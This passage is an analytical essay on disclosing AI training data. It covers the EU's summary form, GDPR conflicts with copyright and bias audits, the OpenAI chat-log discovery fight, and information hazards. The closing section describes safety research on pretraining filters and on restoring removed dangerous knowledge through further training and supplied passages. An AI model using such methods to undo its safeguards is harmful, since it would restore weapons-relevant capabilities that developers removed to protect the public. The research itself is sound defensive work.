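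The summary helps the auditor a little, because the developer must describe the languages in its data with a focus on the EU's official ones, which include Maltese. But the description need not include numbers. A developer could truthfully answer "all the official EU languages" whether its data contained 240 million tokens of Maltese, which is 0.002 per cent of the invented total, or a thousand times as many. Developers report regional or demographic characteristics only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give. The domain list doesn't make up for the missing detail, since many Maltese sites are probably too small to appear on it.

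The biosecurity assessor might learn from the summary that the data includes "scientific text", one of the Commission's suggested descriptions, and the domain list might include some journals' websites. She can't tell whether the licensed half-trillion tokens contain life-science papers. She also learns nothing about what the developer filtered out for safety reasons unless the developer volunteers it.

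### Asking about an unlisted domain

The Commission offers a partial remedy to people whose domains are not on the list. It recommends that developers answer, "in good faith and on a voluntary basis", when rightsholders or others with a legitimate interest ask whether the developer scraped an unlisted domain and trained on protected content from it.

This looks like a weaker version of the membership query that Shen and colleagues describe. The person asks about a domain rather than a particular work. The recommendation covers works that rightsholders themselves made available on particular sites, so it does not obviously extend to a pirated copy elsewhere. It also sets no deadline for answering a request and no penalty for ignoring one, while California's AB 412 would have imposed both.

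The AI Office will not step in to find out either, although Mätzler reports that it now has a complaint tool. Recital 108 of the Act rules out work-by-work checks. The Commission treats the lawfulness of the data as a matter for copyright and data protection law, which other authorities and the courts enforce. It encourages the parties to try mediation or use existing remedies, and mentions Article 8 of the EU's directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, which lets a court order the disclosure of information in an infringement case. A European novelist whose request goes unanswered may therefore have to sue to learn whether she has grounds to sue, the same problem that the California committee's staff found American artists facing.

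### How the Commission arrived at this form

The AI Office consulted on general-purpose AI from 30 July to 18 September 2024 and received more than 430 responses. It showed a preliminary version of the form to participants in the Code of Practice, who had until 31 January 2025 to comment, and planned to adopt the final version in the second quarter of that year, according to Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model* (2025). The final version was late. In June, CCIA Europe (2025), a trade association for technology companies, complained that the form was still missing less than two months before the rules took effect, and asked the Commission to postpone them. The Commission kept the original date and published the form nine days before the duty took effect.

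The industry objected mainly on grounds of secrecy. Open Future quotes a CCIA position paper arguing that developers' trade secrets "need to be safeguarded at all costs" and that sharing "the exact content" used in training would be very sensitive. Open Future replied that nobody had proposed to publish the content itself, only a summary. Its own requests included details of the data's overall composition and diversity, and of the steps developers take to filter, anonymise and break up text.

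Neither Open Future nor the industry got everything it wanted. The Commission's notice includes all the interests that Open Future thought the summary should serve, but the form omits many of the details it wanted for them. Developers do not disclose the composition of their data, and they have to describe only two aspects of processing, opt-outs and illegal content. The industry had to accept the list of domains, which is far more specific than anything California's AB 2013 requires.

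Rightsholders were angrier. Six days after publication, 40 organisations of authors, performers, publishers, journalists and producers signed IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025). They rejected any claim that the form would deliver "sufficient" transparency about most of the works used in training, and called the whole package of AI Act measures a missed opportunity. The European Federation of Journalists, which signed the statement, criticised the 10 per cent limit on domains and wrote that companies could get round their obligations by invoking trade secrets.

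The complaint about domains is sound, at least for anyone with a small website. The complaint about trade secrets is weaker, because the Commission's notice gives developers no general right to leave a field blank on grounds of secrecy. The Commission had already protected secrets when it decided what to ask. This is arguably worse for rightsholders, because they could challenge a developer's unjustified refusal to answer, but not the omission of information the form doesn't require.

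### Pressure for a revision

The European Parliament backed the rightsholders on 10 March 2026 in a resolution that passed by 460 votes to 71, according to ITIF's *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026). The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) calls for an itemised list of all copyright-protected content used in training. It also asks the Commission to improve the form and continue to revise it. The resolution does not bind the Commission.

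An itemised list would be even harder to produce than the one California's legislators abandoned, because it would not be limited to registered works. Most of the hypothetical developer's 10 billion documents would probably belong on it, and nobody could identify the owners of many of them.

The Parliament's other proposal is more practical. If a developer had not fully met its transparency obligations, courts would presume that it had used the work in question, and the developer would have to prove that it had not. The list would be no easier to compile, but missing information would count against the developer instead of the author. However, the presumption depends on the obligations set out in the resolution. If they include a list that nobody can complete, every developer would face the presumption, even if its summary was honest.

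The European Commission defended the form as "a clear and uniform framework" in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). It did not take up the itemised list, and repeated that it would review the form "where necessary". It also promised to explore "complementary mechanisms" to help rightsholders get the information they need, which suggests that it does not think the summary is enough for them. Separately, it is finishing a study of a register of opt-outs that would recognise works by digital fingerprints. Developers could use such a register to see what to leave out of future models, but it would not by itself show what they had already used.

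The European Commission does not appear to have revised the form in 2026. It had raised the possibility of a review in its notice, before enforcement began on 2 August, but its page for the form offers only the version of 24 July 2025. On 29 September it opened a wider consultation on copyright, including the use of protected content in AI, with a deadline of 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). In *Key Issues* (2026), prepared for the consultation, the open-licensing organisation Creative Commons requests, among other things, best practices and mechanisms to put the existing form into effect.

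## Can copyright holders be told what was used without exposing personal data?

Kochetkov (2026) points out in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* that authors generally have no way to learn whether a developer used a particular work, and that the EU's public summary is their only routine source. Kochetkov coded forty legal and policy documents on copyright and AI training, but left out the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, because it governs personal data rather than protected works. This is sensible for a study, but developers can't cleanly separate the two in their training data, because the same text can be both. A man who describes his illness on a health forum, for example, probably owns the copyright in his post, which also contains his personal data.

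### When a list of works is also a list of people

A list of published novels would reveal little personal information. The title and the author's name are already on the cover, and novelists are glad for people to know what they wrote. There may be other objections to such a list, but privacy is a poor reason to withhold it.

Web pages are harder to list without exposing personal data, because a list that lets a blogger find her own posts has to give page addresses. An address like "janesmith.example/my-divorce" reveals the writer's name and her divorce, and forum addresses often contain a username and the thread's title. The copyright in a photograph usually belongs to the photographer, while the privacy interest belongs to the people in the picture. The LAION collection came with an index that, according to Hugging Face, finds every image matching a description. A photographer can use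 it to look for her work, but it also lets a stranger look for pictures of a certain kind of person.

The GDPR applies even if, as developers might argue, these pages were already public. A list also adds to what was online by gathering scattered pages into one file and keeping their addresses after the pages are gone. If the patient deleted his post after the crawl, the list would still show that it had existed, and a stranger could try the address in a web archive.

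In *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency*, Matulionyte lists privacy as a difficulty with publishing datasets, publishing summaries and having someone certify the data. The difficulty is mild for the EU's summary. A domain name can identify a person, but developers list only the largest tenth of the domains they used, and few personal sites are that large. This cut-off frustrates small rightsholders, but it also protects the personal data of many of them.

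### What the GDPR requires

Article 14 of the GDPR requires a company that obtains someone's personal data from another source to tell that person who it is, what it is doing with the data and where the data came from, normally within a month. The invented developer cannot write to everyone mentioned on 5 million domains, and it has no address for most of those people. Article 14 excuses a company from informing people when that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but the company must then protect their interests in other ways, including by making the information public.

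The exemption covers only the duty to volunteer information. If the patient writes to the developer, Article 15 entitles him to a copy of his data and to whatever the developer knows about its source. Article 17 entitles him, in many cases, to have the data erased. Article 5 also limits the developer to the personal data it needs for its purpose (data minimisation) and lets it keep that data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires.

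Rightsholders and data subjects want the same information about sources. The novelist needs the source and date of a copy to judge whether the developer obtained it lawfully. The patient needs the source to find out who else has his post and ask them to delete it too. A public notice that names the datasets and the crawler, and gives the collection dates and an address for requests, would help both without identifying anyone. It would also cover part of what Article 14 and the EU's form each require, so a developer could do much of the work for both at once.

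Such a notice is likely to be too vague. A recital of the GDPR allows general information when the data came from various sources, and a developer may take that as permission to write only "publicly available web pages".

### Keeping evidence and deleting data

Once a developer has named its sources, it still has to decide how long to keep the data. The novelist may not suspect anything for years, and if the developer has deleted the dataset by then, no one can search it for the novel. But the patient would like his post deleted by the time training ends.

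The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data that a company needs to bring or defend a legal claim. This seems to cover a dataset that somebody is already suing over. It is much less clear that it covers 12 trillion tokens kept for a decade in case somebody sues, and a developer that relied on it for that would be using an exception as its normal practice.

The Stack, a public collection of computer code, handles deletion unusually well. Its users must keep their copies up to date, so when a programmer asks for her code to be removed, they must delete it too. But if she later wants to show that a developer trained on her code, she needs a version from before the removal.

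Developers also delete material when privacy can hardly be the reason. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, the authors' lawyers planned a motion over the destruction of "books-related data", according to a July 2026 filing by News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers that includes The New York Times. A duty to keep published books as evidence would hardly affect data subjects' privacy. Privacy is harder to protect when the evidence includes forum posts or private chats, and the parties in the same litigation have long fought over chats.

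### The ChatGPT logs

These chats are output logs, which record what users typed and what ChatGPT answered. The publishers wanted them mainly to find out how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. OpenAI did not build the models from these chats, although developers can use chats to train later models.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. In April 2025 a dozen similar cases went to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles evidence disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete. The order covered temporary chats and the outputs of paying customers' software, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days (Willison, *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*).

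In June, Stein refused to reconsider the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. No doubt some do, but people also delete chats about their health and their marriages, and the order covered all of these chats. The duty to keep new chats ended in September 2025.

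OpenAI presented itself as the defender of its users' privacy. Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, countered that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data. He added that data minimisation includes not keeping data longer than necessary.

#### Twenty million conversations

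Nobody could read all the logs, so the parties negotiated a sample. The publishers proposed 1.4 billion conversations, then 120 million, and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI began removing names, contact details and identifying numbers. The parties then disagreed about whether the publishers would receive the whole sample or only the conversations related to their articles. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample.

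In its objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that a conversation about somebody's finances or immigration status remains private after the name is removed. It gave the example of AOL, which published the search queries of 650,000 supposedly anonymous users in 2006. Two New York Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. OpenAI also complained of a double standard, since Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its own chat logs.

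OpenAI proposed to search the sample of 20 million conversations for strings of words from the plaintiffs' works and hand over the matches. Software would describe the rest by type, so that no outsider had to read them. The publishers estimated that 0.001 to 0.006 per cent of conversations were relevant to their works. That is 200 to 1,200 conversations in the sample, and the others came from people with no part in the case.

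Wang held that the remaining conversations mattered too, because they are evidence of how much people use ChatGPT for things unrelated to news, which OpenAI's fair use defence partly relies on. She thought users had enough protection from the removal of identifying details, a protective order covering the logs, and the reduction of tens of billions of logs to 20 million. Stein upheld her rulings on 5 January 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. That standard is deferential, so he did not have to say whether he would have preferred the search himself.

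OpenAI was right that removing names does not make a conversation anonymous, but its alternative would have required the publishers to trust OpenAI to do the searching. In 2024 they had asked for logs "related to" their content, and OpenAI had replied that it could not readily search those logs. News Plaintiffs now allege that OpenAI had the tools all along and had already run such searches for its own purposes. This is one side's account, and much of the testimony it relies on is redacted, but it helps explain why the publishers insisted on the whole sample.

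#### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI delivered the conversations on 15 December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, or roughly 950 per conversation. Wang called the volume "frankly mindboggling" and told OpenAI to redo the redactions less heavily (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*). A less redacted version followed a week later. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

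The publishers asked for sanctions in July, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). They want the court to bar OpenAI from using any of the 20 million conversations. They say OpenAI skewed the sample by deleting some of the chosen conversations and substituting others.

OpenAI was still using the sample in October. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises a brief in which the company says its expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the sample's 20 million, or about one in 830,000. Both sides have asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial. On 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, but he had not yet ruled.

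The count, whether high or low, would reveal little about the training data. ChatGPT may have fetched an article it reproduces from the web while answering, without any training on it, and an article it doesn't reproduce may still have been in the training data. Evidence about training came instead from the publishers' supervised searches of the datasets and from OpenAI's October brief, which describes using Common Crawl data with a blocklist to filter out the publishers' domains.

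### Looking for one person

To tell the patient whether it holds his forum post, the developer has to search for him, which is a new use of his data. Before he wrote to the developer, it had only his username, in one of 10 billion documents. His request links that username to his real name, so the developer now knows more about him than before. Article 11 of the GDPR partly addresses this. A company need not gather extra information just to identify whose data it holds, but if the person supplies that information, he can exercise his rights.

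The developer also has to check the requester's identity, since an employer or a former partner could send the same username and receive the post. Article 12 lets the developer ask for proof of identity when it has reasonable doubts. But a passport doesn't prove that the requester owns the "bluebird72" account, and it gives the developer another document to protect. Deleting the whole exchange afterwards would reduce the personal data the developer holds, but it would also make it harder for the requester to show that the developer's answer was wrong.

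A developer could answer the patient by using a searchable index of the kind Warso and colleagues describe. But anyone with access to the index could also look up anyone else, so a developer that built one to honour data subjects' rights would have to guard it more carefully than the raw files.

The novelist causes fewer of these problems, because she can send text that is already in bookshops.

### Partial remedies

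Lists of domain names expose few people, but they rarely show whether the developer used a given work. A developer could lower the remaining privacy risk by leaving out domains that contain a person's name. A blogger whose domain was missing would then not know whether the developer had not used her site or had left it off the list to protect her privacy.

Hashing looks more promising at first. A hash function turns a text or a web address into a short code. The same input always gives the same code, and nobody can work back from the code to the input. A developer could publish the codes for everything it used, and an author could compute the code for her own page and look for it in the list.

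But anyone else can do the same with a page they are curious about. An employer who suspects that a forum profile belongs to an employee can hash its address and check whether the page was used. Hashing does not protect short identifiers. There are only 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers, and a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second would get through them in ten seconds. The GDPR generally still treats such hashes as personal data for anyone who can link them back to a person.

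Ordinary hashes also don't work for the author, because changing one comma changes the whole hash, and developers routinely clean up text before training. Looser fingerprints tolerate small changes but produce false matches. The developer could mix a secret key into the calculation to stop strangers from guessing the hashed text, but then the author can't compute the hash either and has to ask the developer. It is probably better for the author to send the developer a fingerprint of her work, as an early draft of California's AB 412 provided, because then nobody has to publish a list.

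It is difficult to redact enough without redacting too much. With light redaction, the AOL problem remains, since a few details about a person's town, job and illness may be enough to identify him. Heavy redaction can destroy the evidence that ChatGPT copied a news article for a user, because privacy tools remove names, dates and figures, and news articles are full of them. Redaction works better in something like the ROOTS search tool, which shows a snippet at a time, than in a bulk delivery of 20 million conversations.

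The remaining option is to search using the claimant's own work, which OpenAI proposed for the logs and AB 412 would have required for training data. This exposes the least personal data, provided the developer replies only with a yes or no, the source and the date, and leaves out the surrounding text. It works best for novels and newspaper articles, and still works poorly for the forty-word forum post. It can also reveal information about other people. A wedding photographer who submits her pictures learns where the developer found them, and therefore where copies of her clients' faces are circulating, even though the clients did not request the search.

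The bigger weakness is that the developer does the searching. A claimant who is told "no" cannot tell whether the search was honest, careless, or run on data from which the developer had already removed material. She could check by inspecting the data herself, but then she would also see everyone else's data.

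## Does checking training data for bias require data that privacy law protects?

To check how a dataset portrays Muslims or people with epilepsy, a bias auditor has to read what strangers wrote and sometimes record their religion or health. European law protects those details more strictly than names and addresses.

### What a bias audit measures

An auditor of training data wants to know who appears in it, in what contexts, and whose text the developer's filters removed. A dataset might mention a group often but mainly in crime reports, or contain little of the group's own writing because a filter removed most of it.

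A list of sources gives only a rough idea of who appears in training data. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied C4, the collection of English web pages that Google used to train T5. They located the servers for 175,000 randomly chosen pages and found that 51.3 per cent of the pages were hosted in the United States. India, which has many millions of English speakers, had only 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States. This comparison is uncertain because an Indian newspaper, for example, may rent a server in Virginia.

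The context in which groups are mentioned is even harder to learn from a list of domains. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in paragraphs containing "Jewish" or "Arab", and found that 73.2 per cent were positive for "Jewish" and 65.7 per cent for "Arab". The gap was only 4.5 percentage points in New York Times articles, and there was none in Al Jazeera articles. A list of domains would include both news sites, but nobody could work out the gap from their names.

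Sometimes only a reader who knows a community can tell whether a text uses its language. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 open text collections for African American English, a variety with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. Their software found it in 0.07 per cent of C4's documents. Three native speakers read 1,054 of the texts the software had picked out from two versions of C4. They found features of the variety in only 23 per cent of the texts the software had rated most likely to contain it. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

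The study also suggests that more than a quarter of the genuine examples in C4 may be unsuitable for a model to imitate, for instance because they reinforce stereotypes. That figure is uncertain because the three readers hardly agreed on which texts were stereotyped.

### Nineteen thousand documents

A random sample lets an auditor both count and read, and a standard formula gives its size. To estimate a share *p* to within a margin *e* at 95 per cent confidence, she needs about

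*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *e*²

documents. The 1.96 sets the confidence level: about 95 per cent of random samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. Suppose a group accounts for 0.5 per cent of the documents and the auditor wants to be right to within 0.1 percentage points. The formula gives 3.84 × 0.005 × 0.995 ÷ 0.001², or about 19,100 documents. The size of the dataset hardly matters, so 19,100 would do for the invented developer's 10 billion documents, provided she draws them at random from all of them.

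About 96 of the 19,100 sampled documents would belong to the group, which is enough to estimate how common the group is but barely enough to describe its documents. If a quarter of the 96 contained stereotypes, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points. Rarer groups need much larger samples. Measuring Maltese, which accounts for one document in 50,000, with the same relative precision would take 4.8 million documents if software did not sort them first. Software can't do all the sorting, because a classifier that wrongly assigned 1 per cent of the other documents in the sample of 19,100 to the group would add about 190 false examples to the 96 real ones.

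Any of these documents may contain personal data, and labelling them can create more. Suppose someone mentions Ramadan in passing on a cookery forum. An auditor who types "Muslim" next to the username has made a searchable record of that person's religion, which may be wrong. She has to make these labels in order to count them, even if she then deletes them and keeps only the totals.

Dodge and colleagues called it infeasible and ethically questionable to guess who had written the pages in C4, so they measured dialect instead. This avoids labelling individual writers by race, but many Black Americans write mostly in standard English, so measuring dialect misses much of their writing.

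### What a random sample exposes

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) show how much personal data an auditor may come across. Their privacy audit examined CommonPool, an open collection of 12.8 billion captioned web images that researchers released in 2023 for training image models. A bias auditor would sample the same kind of material.

The researchers tried to download a random 0.1 per cent of the collection, or 12.8 million items, but about a fifth of the links no longer worked. They used software to flag possible personal details in the captions and in text visible in the images. Because the software often mistook random digits for account numbers, they checked the flagged items by eye. They found passports, driving licences and credit cards with security codes.

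A keyword search for résumés produced 3,634 images, of which 805 were legible and did not look fake. For 168 of these, the researchers found an online profile or news report that matched the résumé on at least three details. Scaling up gives an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 such résumés in the whole collection. Some disclosed the applicant's disability or race, or their children's dates of birth.

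CommonPool's creators supplied a tool that blurs faces. Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 random images and confirmed that 854 of them showed human faces where the original tool had found none. They estimate that the full collection contains 100 to 119 million such images. The true number is probably higher, since the second detector misses faces too.

At these rates, a bias auditor who drew 19,100 pictures would see about 160 with faces that the tool had missed, though many would be too small to recognise. She would probably see no résumés that anyone could trace in this way. Because the most damaging documents are so rare, a sample of millions would include some, but one of this size would mostly miss them.

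The researchers also had to use personal data in some of the ways they were warning about. To show that captions linked full names to sexual orientation, religion or race, they had to find and sort 142 such captions. To confirm that the résumés belonged to real people, they looked those people up on LinkedIn. They kept the images on a secure server, and in the published examples they reworded captions and added false details so that nobody could search for the originals.

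### Permission to use sensitive data

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to examine their data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to "discrimination prohibited under Union law", as quoted in *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024). They must also take measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

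The GDPR restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and gender are not on the list, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), and neither is language, so the auditor who counts Maltese documents needs no special permission to label them. Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally gave developers an exception for bias checks that need sensitive data. *It's complicated* (2025) points out that the exception covered only high-risk systems, so a developer could not use it to count ethnic groups in the data for a general-purpose model.

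The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, replaced Article 10(5) in July 2026 with a broader exception in a new Article 4a, which also covers developers of other AI systems and models, and organisations that use AI systems. The Commission had proposed allowing the processing where necessary, but the Parliament and the Council insisted on "strictly necessary", according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities had asked for the stricter test in January.

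The Omnibus does not require the newly included developers to look for bias. It also postponed Article 10, from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems used in fields such as employment and education, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. At the end of 2026, developers may therefore use sensitive data to check for bias, but Article 10 does not yet require anyone to do so.

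Article 4a sets strict conditions. The developer must be unable to detect and correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must limit reuse of the sensitive data, secure it with measures such as pseudonymisation, control and document who sees it, and record why other data would not suffice. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. No "other parties" may receive the data or have access to it.

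The ban on sharing the data with other parties complicates independent audits. Article 4a seems to let a developer use sensitive data to examine itself but not show that data to an outside auditor. A firm working under the developer's instructions might not count as another party, but it would hardly be independent. The duty to delete the data also complicates audits, because an auditor who arrives after the deletion can see the totals but can't check the labels behind them.

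The requirement to try other data first could also rule out the exception in many cases. If counting dialects is enough to check for bias, the developer cannot use the exception to label people by ethnicity. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* applied a bias-detection tool that needs no demographic data, partly because of uncertainty over how the AI Act and the GDPR interact. But that audit examined an algorithm that scores people, and such a tool would not show who is missing from a collection of web pages.

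### What the word list removed

Filters can cause bias even when a developer only wants to clean up its data. Google excluded from C4 any page containing even one word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the collection without this filter and got 395 million documents instead of 365 million, which let them study what the list had removed.

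In a sample of 100,000 documents that the list removed, only 31 per cent fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law or politics. Among documents that software classified by dialect, the list removed 42 per cent of those in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English. It was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation, including some about same-sex marriage.

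The 42 per cent figure may be unreliable because it depends on the same classifier whose labels native speakers often rejected in the later study. Some of the removed text it labelled "African American English" was probably song lyrics and lists of search terms. But Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filtering methods and found that most were more likely to keep the English associated with white Americans.

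Other filters can remove even more than word lists do. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a list of sexual terms removed between 1 and 4.2 per cent of mentions of named entities, while filters based on documents' similarity to other texts removed between 11.2 and 44.6 per cent.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters, including the C4 list's sexual vocabulary. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, that vocabulary flagged 76.8 per cent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those mentioning cisgender people. Two students read a subset of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so filters probably do somewhat better on ordinary text.

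These filters do little to protect privacy, so a developer who uses them could discard a discussion of same-sex marriage but keep somebody's home address. Stranisci and colleagues also ran Llama-Guard, a Meta model that checks text for harmful content, on 257,210 sentences that had passed all four filters. About a third of its warnings concerned privacy.

An auditor who wants to measure bias in a developer's filtering needs the documents the filter removed. Dodge and colleagues could recreate the documents removed from C4 because Google had published the dataset's code. A company that keeps its rejected documents for auditors also keeps personal data it has no other use for, which is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's rule on data minimisation. The auditor can partly avoid the problem by running public web pages through the developer's filter, as Stranisci and colleagues did with published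 filters. She would not need to see the developer's data to learn whom the filter tends to remove, but she would not learn how much it actually removed.

### Testing the model instead

Shen and colleagues argue that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. This suggests that auditors could more simply test the model's behavior instead of examining its training data. Doing so is also much better for privacy, because the test questions can be about invented people.

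Dodge and colleagues also put 294,000 questions about 15 ethnicities to UnifiedQA, a version of T5 fine-tuned to answer questions. A typical question described an Arab woman and a Jewish woman taking classes together and asked which of them was a bad driver. The model's answers tended to favour Jewish people and disfavour Arabs. The researchers didn't need anyone's personal data to find this.

Such a test can't identify the cause. If a model misunderstands African American English, the developer may have collected too little of it, deleted it with a word list, or trained the model badly afterwards. Each of these problems needs a different fix. Word counts in C4 pointed Dodge and colleagues to a possible source of their model's bias. The counts matched the bias and varied between websites, so a developer could try changing the mix of websites.

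The match does not prove that the text caused the bias, as Dodge and colleagues acknowledge. UnifiedQA could have picked up some of the bias during fine-tuning. Testing this would require retraining the model on altered data and repeating the questions, which is expensive for a large model.

It therefore makes sense to test the model first and open the data only to explain a bias the tests find. The auditor can then look for one group instead of a dozen and label fewer people. A failed test would also help a European developer show that using sensitive data was strictly necessary. However, the auditor will find only the biases she thinks to test for, and she may overlook the same groups as the people who collected the data.

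## Can disclosure about training data help someone cause harm?

Disclosing details of training data can endanger people who do not appear in it if those details help someone make a weapon, break into a computer or find illegal images. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

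Bostrom distinguishes several ways disclosure can help someone cause harm. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which is enough when a capable person can work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to material that is already public. There are many ways to do harm, so pointing out the most promising one saves a person a long search.

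Much training data comes from the open web, so attention hazards are probably the most common kind here. Suppose that one in a million of the invented developer's 10 billion documents, or 10,000 in total, would help somebody make a biological weapon. If a filter catches 99 per cent of them, it misses 100. The developer can safely publish the 99 per cent figure, but it should not publish a list of the 100 missed documents, even if anyone can read each of them online. The list would save someone trying to make a weapon from having to search through 10 billion documents.

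Clumsy secrecy is also risky because, as Bostrom points out, an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. A developer that published a full list of sources with a few entries blacked out would invite that inference. It would do better to describe all its sources in general enough terms that nothing needs blacking out.

### What a dangerous-capability assessor wants to know

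Assessors mostly test models. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* lists the usual methods: automated tasks such as multiple-choice questions, red-teaming (in which people or other models try to draw out harmful abilities), and randomised trials. Information about training data is a useful addition to these tests because it can be available before there is a model to test. According to *From capability uplift to capability governance*, the US National Academies treat the availability of data as a leading indicator of what AI will be able to do in biology. Knowing what a model was trained on also helps an assessor decide what to test for. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders can't easily judge a model's capabilities when they can't examine its training data.

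The biosecurity assessor in the earlier example wanted to know what hazardous material the data included, how the developer filtered it and how well the filter worked. Colleagues would want to know the same things about chemical weapons or code that exploits software flaws.

How well the filter worked is the hardest of these to establish. When one document in a million is hazardous, a random sample would help the assessor even less than it helped the auditor looking for Maltese, so she has to run known hazardous documents through the filter. If she tests 300 and the filter catches them all, she can be about 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of documents of that kind (by the "rule of three", 3 ÷ 300). She learns nothing about kinds of document she didn't include. She also has to protect the collection of hazardous documents she used for the test.

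### Does removing data change what a model can do?

These questions matter only if the content of training data affects a model's dangerous abilities. The best public evidence that it does comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), for which the researchers trained language models from scratch with and without biology text that might bear on weapons. The models were fairly small, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and each trained on 550 billion tokens. As a stand-in for truly dangerous knowledge, which they avoided, the researchers used public test questions on harmless facts about viruses and laboratory techniques that somebody working on a weapon would also need.

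The researchers' filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, which another AI model had drawn up from 24,453 biology papers. A classifier could then check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. For most of the training, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, 8.42 per cent of the total. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing that training did.

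The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the test, in which they could not compare the answer choices. Their general knowledge did not measurably decline. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by further training the finished models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant science. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this further training as models whose safeguards had been added after the initial training.

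The protection has a large gap, because a filtered model answered well when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer. A model that can search the web may therefore find much of the information its developer removed. Every defence the researchers tried failed against further training combined with a supplied passage.

Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). Removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data lowered the model's score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would have scored 25 per cent, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 points). The model's harmless abilities did not drop significantly.

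One of the same researchers' classifiers sorted artificial test documents most accurately, scoring 0.96 out of 1, but filtering with it failed. When they added it as a second step to a classifier that needed less compute and trained a model on the filtered data, the model did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data. An assessor who knew only the classifier's accuracy would have been badly misled, so she also needs to know how the trained model performed.

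Filters may work better if they remove smaller pieces of text. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, researchers from Anthropic and Stanford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. With this filtering, a model of 1.8 billion parameters needed about 7,000 times as much compute to learn medicine, but it still learned related subjects.

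#### Hacking

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot provided an example from a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it was about to release for anyone to download. After Moonshot removed cyberattack material from training, the model's score on an in-house hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81.0 per cent, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The company said it did not want a freely downloadable model to extend what AI can do in cyberattacks.

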